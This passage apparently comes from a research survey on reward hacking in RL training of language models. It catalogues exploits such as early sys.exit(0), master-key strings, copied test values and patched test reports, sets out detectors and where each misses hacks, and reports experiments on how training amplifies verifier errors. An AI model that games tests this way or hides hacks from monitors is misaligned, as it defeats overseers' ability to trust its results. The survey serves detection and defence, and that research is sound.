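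As with the pooled strings, these rates measure whether each prompt has some response that succeeds. An attack that succeeds on 28 of 49 tasks may have used one procedure 28 times or found 28 unrelated bugs. Some of the patches clearly special-case the tests. One Django patch makes the required change only for the file names used in the test, and a patch for a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, is a table of the 16 tested queries. To establish a strategy-level exploit, someone would have to state the method behind such patches as a procedure and try it on other tasks.

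An attacker can also miss faults that simple templates find. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an agent built on Sonnet 5.5 failed to get a wrong result past any of 61 graders. Rajan then automatically corrupted the reference results for 40 tasks, for example by rescaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong result, and the agent had failed against four of those five. One grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the other values were missing.

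### What each probe needs in advance

| Probe | Output-level exploits | Strategy-level exploits | Instance-specific errors | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Yes, for the strings tried | No | Only by chance | The string |
| Search of a model's predictions | Yes, for short strings | No | Some | A judge whose scores the tester can read, and some problems |
| Mutation templates | Yes | Yes, for the procedures written down | Some | The procedure, and often the correct answer |
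| Samples from the starting model | If the model already uses them | If the model already uses them | Yes, the common ones | The starting model and a stricter check |
| Attack on each task | Possible, but needs a test on other tasks | Possible, but needs a test on other tasks | Yes | A capable attacker and a correct solution |

A tester can often work out the string for an output-level exploit against a test harness by reading the code, then confirm it on a few tasks. A judge model has no code that lists what it accepts, so the tester has to try known strings and search for others.

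Strategy-level exploits are harder to test for. A template tests only a procedure that someone has already thought of, and sampling can find an unfamiliar one only if the starting model uses it often enough. Both could miss a procedure that the policy first uses halfway through training, unless the attacker finds an example and someone recognises the method behind it.

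## What tests and monitors of a trained model can find

Once training has started, a tester can examine what the policy writes instead of guessing at exploits in advance. But the responses and verdicts alone can't show whether accepted errors exist, because the training record looks the same either way. Moya and colleagues also prove that even a tester who knows such errors exist can't rely on the record to identify them.

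The accepted `sys.exit(0)` on the vowel task is an error if the task was to count vowels. If the task was only to end with status zero, the exit is correct and other accepted programs are errors. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, so a monitor that uses only the record answers "error" with the same probability a in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − a in the first case and a in the second, and at least one of these is 50% or more. Any automatic correction to training that uses only the record has the same problem, because a change that makes errors rarer in one case can make correct responses rarer in the other.

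An audit can settle the question. Someone checks whether an accepted response is correct and records the result, which rules out every account of the task that is inconsistent with it. Other detectors use substitutes that take less work than an audit, and what each detector can find depends on its substitute.

### Repeated text and short answers

Counting repeated responses can expose an exploit only when correct answers to different tasks differ. Suppose a training step contains 16 responses to each of 16 coding tasks, and the policy writes a bare `sys.exit(0)` 5% of the time. About 13 of the 256 programs will then be identical across different tasks. Genuine solutions to different tasks almost never match, so even this low rate stands out. The method doesn't work for yes/no questions, because correct answers to those often repeat too.

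Monitoring response length would similarly have revealed the master-key run, in which responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and most of the collapsed runs in *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which the policy learned to write nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that those policies settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

Neither statistic should detect copied test values, since each table of values is different and about as long as a short program. In a related experiment on copied answers, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* trained one model on mathematics problems whose ID numbers gave away the answers, and another on the same problems without the leak. The length of the written reasoning and the KL divergence changed in similar ways for both models, so neither measure revealed the copying.

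A count of whole responses would also miss a policy that puts the same early exit inside otherwise different programs. Counting fragments would find the exit, but `return` also appears in nearly every honest program. The count would therefore need to look for fragments that have become much more common than in the starting model's responses. It would still miss instance-specific errors, because each one occurs in a different program that looks like an honest attempt.

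### Held-out tests

A held-out test is one the policy can't read while it writes its solution. For the vowel task, it might be `count_vowels("queue") == 4`. Both the counter that omits u and the table copied from the visible tests fail it.

Let b be the share of possible inputs on which a program gives the wrong result, and suppose the tester draws k hidden tests independently. The probability that at least one of them fails is

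`1 − (1 − b)^k`

For a copied table, b is close to 1, so a single hidden test is usually enough. Ten hidden tests have a 65% chance of catching a bug that affects one input in ten, but only a 10% chance of catching a bug that affects one input in a hundred.

The formula assumes that the program's results reach the comparison, and an early exit prevents this. If the hidden tests come after the submission in the same process, `sys.exit(0)` passes all of them, however many there are. The always-equal object and the patched test report would also pass any number of hidden tests.

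Unlike hidden inputs, the strict evaluator that Hu and colleagues built stops the exit but not copied values. To catch both exploits, a tester needs hidden inputs and a separate process. For a judge model, the closest equivalent to a hidden test is a program that compares the final answer with the reference. A response containing only a colon would fail this comparison.

#### Hidden tests in *EvilGenie*

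*EvilGenie* has the fullest comparison of hidden tests with other detectors. Three commercial coding agents (Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro) attempted 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The team hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks. Three were heuristics, the study's name for methods that work on many inputs but not all. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

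The published percentages imply seven more hacks that this rule did not flag. Three failed a visible test, so they would have earned no reward in training. The other four passed every test. Three of those four were on the nine problems that the study calls ambiguous, whose tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem description. In the fourth, Gemini removed the time limit from the test script, but its solution was correct. On the unambiguous problems, the hidden tests therefore missed no incorrect program written by a reward hacker, though there were very few such programs.

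The hidden tests did miss some heuristics. Three of Claude Code's wrong programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Hidden tests drawn at random from a collection share its gaps, so the tests that are best at catching copying may be little help in catching an instance-specific error. A failed test also doesn't show which kind of error caused the failure, since a copied table and a missing vowel produce the same result.

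The study's check for changed test files found only six cases, all in Gemini's runs, and the submitted solution was correct in every one. One was the edit already mentioned, and in the other five Gemini deleted the test script after its solution had passed. The check would have missed an early exit, which leaves the test files unchanged.

### Renaming objects and checking the same answer again

Helff and colleagues used isomorphic perturbation testing to count the answers that listed trains by name. The method adds one fact to the record, that the names in a puzzle have no meaning.

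Take a puzzle with two trains. The eastbound one, `train0`, has a red car, and the westbound one, `train1`, has a blue car. The tester takes the model's answer, renames the trains to `t1` and `t2` and the cars to `c1` and `c2`, and leaves the colours as they were. If Φ is the renaming, T the original puzzle and H the answer, then H is a shortcut when

`H passes on T and H fails on Φ(T)`

The answer `eastbound(train0).` fails because the new puzzle doesn't contain `train0`. The rule "trains with a red car are eastbound" contains no names, so it gives the same labels as before. A rule without names can never cause a false alarm. The method needs only the model's answer, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

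The renaming test misses any wrong answer that passes under every naming. If the verifier did not check the westbound trains, `eastbound(T).`, which makes every train eastbound, would pass before and after the renaming. An answer that identifies each eastbound train by a unique combination of colours and lengths instead of by name would also pass both times, even though it is still only a list. Both examples are deductions from the definition, since the experiments measured only lists of names in one family of logic puzzles.

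The same idea works for code if the tester knows a suitable change for each task:

| Task | Visible test | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | `add(2, 3) == 5` | Swap the numbers: `add(3, 2) == 5` |
| Reverse a string | `reverse("abc") == "cba"` | Replace the letters consistently: `reverse("xyz") == "zyx"` |
| Count vowels | `count_vowels("banana") == 3` | Shuffle the letters: `count_vowels("nabana") == 3` |

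A copied table crashes on all three changed tests. These tests need no new expected values, so they take less work to write than hidden tests. But the counter that omits u still passes, because shuffling "banana" never introduces a u. The early exit also passes if the changed tests run in the same harness. A master key should still work too, because if a judge accepts a colon on almost every arithmetic question, changing the names of the people in the question is unlikely to alter its verdict.

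### Judges that read the finished work

A judge model that looks for cheating applies its own understanding of the task, so it could in principle recognise all four kinds of wrong response. How reliably it does so depends on how obvious each one is.

In *EvilGenie*, an LLM judge read the problem description and the final program, then classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. Human reviewers confirmed 12 hacks among the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. As judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on the clear problems, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. Both missed hacks involved a test with a wrong expected value. The judge couldn't see the tests, so a program that matched the wrong value may have looked like an ordinary mistake.

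These results are evidence that judges can detect copied tests, the only category of hack that the study reports for Codex and Claude Code. They don't show whether judges can detect early exits. People mainly reviewed submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so the study may not have counted hacks that every method missed.

On longer tasks, false alarms can outnumber true ones. *EvilGenie* cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found 18 hacks in 789 runs. METR's detection reportedly missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of other runs. At those rates, the 789 runs would produce about 15 true alarms and 35 false ones.

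#### Comparing several attempts

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* tests whether judges detect reward hacks better when they can compare attempts. It uses 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of which contain no hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts on request, and three software engineers reviewed them.

GPT-5.2 had the highest score when judging one transcript at a time, at 45%, and reached 63% when judging transcripts in groups. These figures are macro F1 scores, which also count false alarms, although the paper sometimes describes them as the share of hacks found. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest transcript when judging them one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged transcripts in groups of ten.

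The judges also had to describe the hack. They scored between 0.6 and 0.95 on what the benchmark calls syntactic hacks, such as changed tests and hard-coded outputs, and between 0 and 0.4 on semantic hacks, such as padding code with comments or using leaked information. The syntactic-semantic division doesn't match the one between fixed outputs and procedures. Hard-coding expected values is strategy-level but counts as syntactic, while a fixed block of comments that a policy added to every program would count as semantic. The benchmark's 54 categories do not include an early exit.

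Judges also did better as the share of honest transcripts in a group rose from 25% to 90%. This suggests that monitoring during training may work less well when the policy exits early in all eight responses to a prompt, because the judge then has no honest attempt to compare them with. Adding some of the starting model's responses to the group might help, but the benchmark does not test this.

Instance-specific errors are harder for judges, because the program may be an honest attempt with a subtle bug. Judges in the contrastive benchmark often dismissed poor solutions as bad engineering. Those judges date from January 2026 or earlier, so the best current models would probably score higher. In an exploratory test on MBPP, Zhang had two frontier models judge wrong programs that had passed the original tests. The models were weak at recognising their own errors, and even the best judge did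 much worse on those than on a smaller model's errors.

### Written reasoning and the effort behind it

Some exploits leave nothing suspicious in the answer. For example, a model that copies a leaked number gives the right answer, and only its reasoning could show where the number came from. Monitors that read the reasoning can catch such exploits only if the model writes down what it does.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning detected hacks better than one that saw only the outcomes. But when the monitor's verdicts counted towards the reward, as *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* recounts, models learned to hack without revealing their intent in their reasoning. After such training, an early exit would still be visible in the submitted code, but a copied answer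 might leave no visible sign.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* measures effort by how early in its reasoning a model can earn the reward, so the measure works even if the reasoning never mentions a hack. The tester cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and records the average reward. The tester then plots reward against the share of reasoning used. The area under this curve is large if the model can earn the reward almost from the start. The threshold is the average area for the starting model, which is assumed not to hack.

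The team trained models on four separate loopholes:

| Task | Loophole | What the model can do | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as the problem ID | Copy the number | Procedure |
| Mathematics | The verifier accepts any negative number | Add a minus sign | Constant fragment |
| Code | The prompt contains a solution | Copy the program | Procedure |
| Code | The verifier accepts any program containing `else` | Add the word | Constant fragment |

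When a model copies a correct number or program from a hint, its answer is right, so the grader has not accepted an error. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* counts such a response as a hack if the model fails when the hint is wrong. No held-out test could distinguish this kind of hack from a real solution.

In one comparison on the copied numbers in mathematics, the effort measure reached an F1 score near 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On the copied programs, the effort measure scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

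With the negative-number loophole, a single fixed answer, −1, would pass on every question. The models instead worked through the problem and put a minus sign in front of their result, giving answers such as −115,200. The monitor usually missed this because the reasoning looked normal. The effort measure detected it because the models already gave negative answers when the tester cut their reasoning short.

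Copied test values should also score as low effort because they are in the prompt from the start. So should an early exit, if the model reasons before writing it. The experiments included neither. The test can't be applied to a response of just "Thought Process:", which has no reasoning to cut. The team had to leave out the smallest model on the `else` loophole for the same reason, because it had stopped writing reasoning. An instance-specific error usually comes from a real attempt, so it should look like ordinary effort.

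The method can also suggest where to look for an unknown loophole. The team used effort scores to split responses to a mixed set of problems into two groups, then asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the answers hidden in the problem IDs. It did not find them when the groups were based on the reasoning monitor's labels. This worked for one artificial leak. Overthinking, in which a model goes on reasoning after it knows the answer, could also raise the scores of honest responses. The paper warns that penalising low effort in training might teach a model to make its hacks appear only after a full piece of reasoning.

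### Directions and probes in the activations

Activation monitors measure the numbers a model computes internally as it processes or generates text. A tester needs labeled examples to interpret these numbers, and the choice of examples limits what the tester can conclude about new exploits.

#### A direction taken from ordinary sentences

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, obtained their examples from outside programming. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts. In one pair, a worker closes support tickets without fixing anything to raise a score, or fixes the underlying problem properly. Sixty pairs supplied the direction and twenty served as a check. For each pair, they recorded the model's activations at the last token, h⁺ for the shortcut and h⁻ for the alternative, and then averaged the differences:

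`d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)`

A new response with activations h gets the score h · d. A high score means its activations resemble those for the shortcut sentences.

In the experiment, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained with reinforcement learning on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models couldn't see the tests, but they could replace `run_tests()`, the function that ran them, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

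For about the first ten steps, the models often replaced the function but rarely benefited, because they filled it with their own assertions and their solutions failed those assertions. On one problem, Phi's function included the false assertion that "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, with little success. After that, they again replaced the function, this time with one that only printed a message such as "All tests passed."

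The exploit thus changed from test code that varied with the task to a constant fragment. Both models showed the same pattern across all five random seeds. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned from the honest attempts what would pass. A simpler explanation is that a print statement works even when the model doesn't have the right answers.

The return to hacking depended on how often honest solutions earned reward. On easier problems, Phi kept producing honest solutions, while the weaker Llama still went back to hacking. Lowering the limit on how many correct responses could influence each update made hacking return sooner.

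The shortcut score rose with the hacking rate. Its AUC was 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest response 97% of the time. For control directions for wordiness, formality and code style, the figure was 51 to 57%, where 50% is chance. Similar directions for deception and evaluation awareness tracked the hacking less closely. The directions taken from the models before and after training were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

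This is good evidence that a direction from ordinary sentences can transfer to code. But the study tested only one exploit, replacing the test function, so it doesn't measure transfer between fixed text and copied values.

#### Using the score during training

Wu and Tang also used the score to reduce the reward for hacking. In their more successful version, a response with an above-average shortcut score has its reward r changed to

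`r × (1 − α × σ(z))`

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the group's average. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is between 0.5 and 1 for these responses. With α = 1 and z = 1, a successful hack worth 3.5 still earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. With α = 2 and the same z, the hack earns −1.62. This may explain why Phi's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1 to 2.

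| Training with access to the test function | Phi: attempts that hack | Phi: problems solved | Llama: attempts that hack | Llama: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

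The team measured the share of problems that models solved without access to the test function. Models that never had access during training solved 15.2% and 6.8%, so the penalty recovered most of the lost ability. The penalty's advantage over the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was fairly small, and Phi still replaced the tests in a quarter of its attempts.

Wu and Tang describe the score used in training as coming from the last token of the prompt, but the prompt is the same for every response in a group, so that score couldn't distinguish between them. Presumably it comes from the response. The method also compares each score with the group's average, so if every response in a group is a hack, some will still score below average and go unpenalized.

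#### Probes trained on whole models

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game their evaluation. They then trained a classifier to identify from the activations which version was writing, and used its average output over a response as the monitor's score.

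They then applied the monitor to versions whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacks. With GPT-4o's judgments as the correct labels, the F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The monitor's score rose with the share of hacks in the training data.

This shows transfer to new mixtures of the same two datasets, not to a new kind of exploit. The labels also marked which model wrote a text rather than whether the text was a hack, so the classifier could have relied on some other difference between the datasets, such as style. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning but late in Qwen's, so a monitor that stops reading early would work better on Llama.

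#### Probes in an environment with fixed attacks

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) covers the exploits that the other two studies lack. Its models, which include Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, solve competition problems in a pytest harness with three weaknesses: the early exit, the always-equal object and the patched test report. A complete version of the harness supplies the true score. The models see only the problem statement, so they can't copy values from the hidden tests. The environment is therefore suitable for studying largely fixed attacks, but not for testing whether a probe would transfer from them to exploits that copy test values.

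According to Zhang's summary of the work, the activation signals rose as models trained on the flawed reward. In a branch of the experiment that used the correct reward instead, hacking fell to 3%, but the models kept the underlying ability. Tests of that branch's outputs would find few hacks, so activations may hold information that outputs don't. Zhang points out that a rising signal doesn't prove that training created the tendency, because training may only have selected responses that the starting model already gave.

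An activation probe for shortcuts probably wouldn't detect the missing vowel. If the model counts vowels but omits one by mistake, its computation need not resemble deliberate cheating. It is harder to predict whether the probe would detect a master key, because a policy that has written "Thought Process:" thousands of times may not represent it as a shortcut.

### Which detector finds which exploit

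In the table, "measured" means that an experiment tested this combination or a close equivalent, and "reasoned" means that the verdict follows from how the detector works.

| Detector | What it adds to the record | Early exit | Master key | Copied test values | Instance-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and length | An idea of what normal answers look like | Yes, if the whole text repeats (reasoned) | Yes (measured) | No (reasoned; measured for copied hints) | No (reasoned) |
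| Held-out tests in the same harness | New inputs and expected values | No (reasoned) | Does not apply | Yes (measured) | Sometimes (measured) |
| Visible tests in a separate, strict evaluator | A safer way to run the program | Yes (measured) | Does not apply | No (measured) | No (reasoned) |
| Renaming or similar changes | A change that shouldn't matter | No (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | Yes (reasoned; measured for listed labels) | Usually not (reasoned) |
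| Judge of the finished program | An understanding of the task | Probably (reasoned) | Probably (reasoned) | Yes (measured) | Weakly (measured) |
| Judge that compares attempts | The same, plus honest attempts for contrast | Probably, while some attempts are honest (reasoned) | The same (reasoned) | Often (measured) | Weakly (measured for poor solutions) |
| Reasoning effort | The starting model's usual effort | Yes, if the model reasons first (reasoned) | Not if there is no reasoning (reasoned) | Yes (reasoned; measured for copied hints) | No (reasoned) |
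| Activation directions and probes | Labelled sentences or models | Probably (measured for a replaced test function) | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not (reasoned) |

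## The learnability argument for identical outputs

Early exits and master keys matter most if training tends to find them. An argument that it will rests on four premises:

1. The verifier wrongly accepts the same response on most prompts.
2. The policy already writes that response occasionally.
3. The same parameters produce the policy's responses to every prompt.
4. Rewarding the response on one prompt also makes it more likely on others.

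The conclusion is that training will amplify the response, so rewarding the early exit on one toy task leads to more early exits on the others.

The argument does not account for competition from correct programs, which also earn rewards. And if a reward on one prompt carries over to others, a penalty on a prompt where the exploit fails carries over too. Li and colleagues measured these effects in a model small enough for exact calculation and compared the results with a simple baseline in which training favours neither correct responses nor errors.

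### Training as a filter

Suppose training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β. The best possible policy then has a known form:

`π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)`

Here π_ref is the starting model and r is the verifier's reward, 1 or 0. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

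Suppose the starting model writes a correct vowel counter 30% of the time, the early exit 10% of the time, and programs that the verifier rejects the other 60%. With β = 0.5 the factor is e², about 7.39, and the three shares become 62%, 21% and 17%. The exit is about twice as common as before, but it still makes up a quarter of the accepted programs. Li and colleagues call this share, averaged over prompts, the hack fraction. The optimal policy has the same hack fraction as the starting model.

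The hack fraction has to be an average over prompts, because pooling all the responses can make it appear to change when it has not. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of responses on an easy prompt, all of them correct, and 10% on a hard prompt, where half of the accepted responses are wrong. Errors then make up 5% of all accepted responses. If filtering raises both acceptance rates to 100%, errors make up 25%, even though the mix of accepted responses on each prompt is unchanged. In the multiplication experiment, pure filtering would raise the pooled share of errors by 0.057. A growing share of errors among all rewarded responses therefore does not by itself show that training favours errors.

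Actual training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps can change the mix even on a single prompt. In a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, the log of the ratio between two accepted responses changes at a rate proportional to

`(π₁ − π₂) × (1 − V)`

where V is the pass rate on that prompt. The more common response pulls ahead. In the vowel example the rate is (0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 in favour of the correct counter, and it would favour the exit if the exit had been the more common one. This effect has nothing to do with universality, since it involves only one prompt.

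### How other prompts push a response up or down

To include the other prompts, Li and colleagues use an equation from earlier work on how fine-tuning changes a model's responses:

`d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) × Σ_x′ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]`

The left side is the rate at which response y becomes more likely on prompt x. The right side sums a contribution from each of the N prompts x′, where y′ ranges over the policy's possible responses to x′. K is the inner product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′). If K is positive, a small parameter change that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. The covariance is positive when the responses accepted on x′ tend to be the ones with a high K.

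If each prompt had its own parameters, K would be zero between different prompts and only the term for x itself would remain.

Now take one wrong string h, and suppose that rewarding h on any prompt affects h on the others with strength κ, while other responses have no effect on it. Each prompt x′ then contributes

`κ × π(h | x′) × (r(x′, h) − V)`

The pushes of 1 − V and −V are the same as for the string accepted on 30% of prompts, but each is now weighted by how often the policy writes h on that prompt. The total is positive when the effective universality exceeds the pass rate:

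`u_eff > V, where u_eff = Σ_accepting κ π(h | x′) / Σ_all κ π(h | x′)`

Effective universality can be very different from plain universality. Suppose a verifier accepts h on one task out of four and the pass rate is 50%. If the policy writes h 3% of the time on every task, then u_eff = u = 0.25 and the pushes add up to 0.03 × 0.5 − 0.09 × 0.5 = −0.03, leaving out κ and the division by N. If the policy writes h 9% of the time on the accepting task and 1% on each of the others, then u_eff = 0.75 and the total is +0.03. Training therefore pushes h down in the first case and up in the second, even though the verifier and the string are the same.

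The verifier's overall error rate does not appear in the condition, and the threshold still rises with the pass rate during training.

The condition covers only a string's effect on itself, but in the models that Li and colleagues trained, the other cross-prompt effects were about as large. They compared the condition's predictions with exact calculations at various points in training. The predicted direction was right for 93% of the 28 averages over groups of prompts, but for only 70% of individual prompts. A simpler formula based on plain universality was right for 71% of the averages and 53% of individual prompts, the latter close to chance.

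### Sixty-four multiplication problems

The experiment uses the 64 multiplication problems with two factors from 2 to 9. Responses always have two digits, so Li and colleagues could compute the exact probability of each of the 100 possible responses. The policy is a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. After initial supervised training, it solved some problems up to 90% of the time and others almost never. This training also included a small share of the wrong answers that the verifier would later accept. The policy started reinforcement learning with 44.1% accuracy and a hack fraction of 0.128.

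The verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong string on each prompt. The wrong string is different for every prompt at a universality of 1/64 and the same for all 64 prompts at a universality of 1. The shared string could be "97", since that is never a correct answer. The number of accepted errors is 64 in both cases, so counting them would not distinguish the two.

After 400 steps with the Adam optimiser, the mean hack fraction over ten runs was 0.025 at the lowest universality and 0.160 at the highest. Accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively. The two conditions clearly differ, but these runs are weak evidence of amplification, because one run with the universal string ended at 0.56 and the other nine averaged about 0.11, slightly below the starting value. Training mostly suppressed the errors accepted on only one prompt, and suppressed the universal error much less.

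The hack fraction varied more with universality under other training methods. With GRPO and groups of eight sampled responses, it ended 0.103 below its starting value at the lowest universality and 0.663 above it at the highest. With plain gradient descent (SGD), the final hack fraction was 0.051 at the lowest universality and 1.000 at the highest, and accuracy with the universal string fell to zero.

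#### The size of the training steps

For these main results, Li and colleagues chose the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier's reward within 0.001 of the best. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. This table shows how much the hack fraction changed at fixed learning rates, excluding the two settings where training broke down.

| Method | Learning rate | Change, string accepted on one prompt | Change, string accepted on all prompts |
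|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| SGD | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| SGD | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

The universal string does better than the single-prompt strings in every row, so that ranking is robust. Whether either kind grows depends on the step size. Training with small steps suppressed even the universal string, while training with large steps amplified even the errors accepted on only one prompt.

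The final reward does not indicate how much the hack fraction changed. With the universal string, the final reward was 1.000 at Adam learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, while the change in the hack fraction ranged from +0.028 to +0.869.

A KL penalty moved the policy back towards the filter baseline, as the theory predicts, but this wasn't always an improvement. For the single-prompt strings, a coefficient of 0.3 removed the useful suppression, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%.

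#### Giving each prompt its own model

To test whether shared parameters cause the difference, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, with the same starting weights, and trained each copy only on its prompt. The effect of universality almost disappeared. Each doubling added 0.0210 to the change in the hack fraction in the shared model and 0.0019 in the copies. With the universal string, the copies' hack fraction fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 95.9%.

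At the lowest universality, sharing parameters cut the typical odds of the wrong string against the correct answer to about 37% of their value with the copies. At the highest, it raised them about eightfold. This is the best evidence for the part of the argument about shared parameters, because both versions had the same architecture and starting weights.

#### Two ways to fix the verifier

In another test, the verifier accepted two wrong strings on each of 64 prompts, one shared by all the prompts and one specific to each prompt. One patch made the verifier reject the shared string, and the other made it reject all the prompt-specific strings. Each patch therefore eliminated 64 accepted errors.

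At a learning rate of 0.001, the model reached 98.7% accuracy after the first patch and 90.9% after the second. At 0.003, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it would not have shown which patch worked better.

Sharing parameters across prompts accounts for most of the 38-point gap at the higher learning rate but perhaps none of the 8-point gap at the lower one. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt also did 6 points better after the first patch, because the starting model did not write the two kinds of string equally often. If the effects add up, sharing explains about 32 points of the larger gap and 2 of the smaller, and the 2 could be noise. Fixing universal errors first is therefore worthwhile, but the benefit depends heavily on the learning rate.

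### How many prompts have to accept the response

The main experiment made it easier for strings accepted on only some prompts to become more common. Changing the verifier also changed the earlier supervised training, so the starting model wrote each wrong string mainly on prompts where the verifier would accept it. When the verifier accepted a string on a quarter of prompts, those prompts accounted for 68% of the model's total probability on that string.

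Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a fixed starting model that wrote the same wrong string about equally often on every prompt, and varied only which prompts accepted it. Training now suppressed the string at every universality tested from 1/64 to 1/2. It amplified the string only when all prompts accepted it, and the increase was clear only at the higher learning rate, where the hack fraction rose by 0.439. They did not test universalities between 1/2 and 1.

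The premise that "most prompts" accept the string is therefore too vague. If a policy ends up passing 95% of the time, training will eventually make it less likely to write a string that 80% of prompts accept, unless it can recognise those prompts and writes the string mainly on them.

Universality predicted changes in the odds of an accepted error better than the verifier's error rate did. When Li and colleagues varied both eightfold, universality explained 43% of the variance in those changes, and the error rate explained 12%. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey of larger models that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. But nobody has yet estimated u_eff for a real language model and verifier. The flat error rate on MBPP looks more like inheritance than like the suppression of single-prompt errors in the multiplication runs.

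### Whether the policy already writes it

Egashira and colleagues tested more directly, in language models, the premise that the policy occasionally writes the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately faulty verifiers.

They distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on the question or anything else in the response. For example, a verifier might flip a coin for each wrong answer and accept it on heads. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or other features of the response, as when a verifier accepts any text that contains a certain word. A policy can't learn to influence a coin flip, so random error rates stay constant during training, whereas systematic error rates can rise as the policy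 learns what triggers them. All the exploits discussed so far rely on systematic errors, and the vowel counter that omits u also makes them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
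| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did little harm even at a rate of 50%. With "Certainly", accuracy improved and then levelled off early, because nearly every response earned the reward whether or not the sum was right. With "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The same pattern appeared in runs with other random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

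#### The behaviour around the word

Both verifiers would have given full reward to a correct solution with the word added. The models trained on "Certainly" did roughly this, while those trained on "python" learned to write code and make up its output. Training reinforces whole responses, so a reward for one word also strengthens whatever usually comes with it. In the starting models, "python" apparently came with code that the models couldn't run.

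To measure whether a trigger comes with good or bad answers, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

`C(t) = average of A*(y) over sampled responses y that contain trigger t`

A* is the group-relative advantage that a response would have under a perfect verifier. In a group of four responses with one correct answer, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, and one that appears in two wrong answers has −0.58.

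They then trained OLMo about sixty times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
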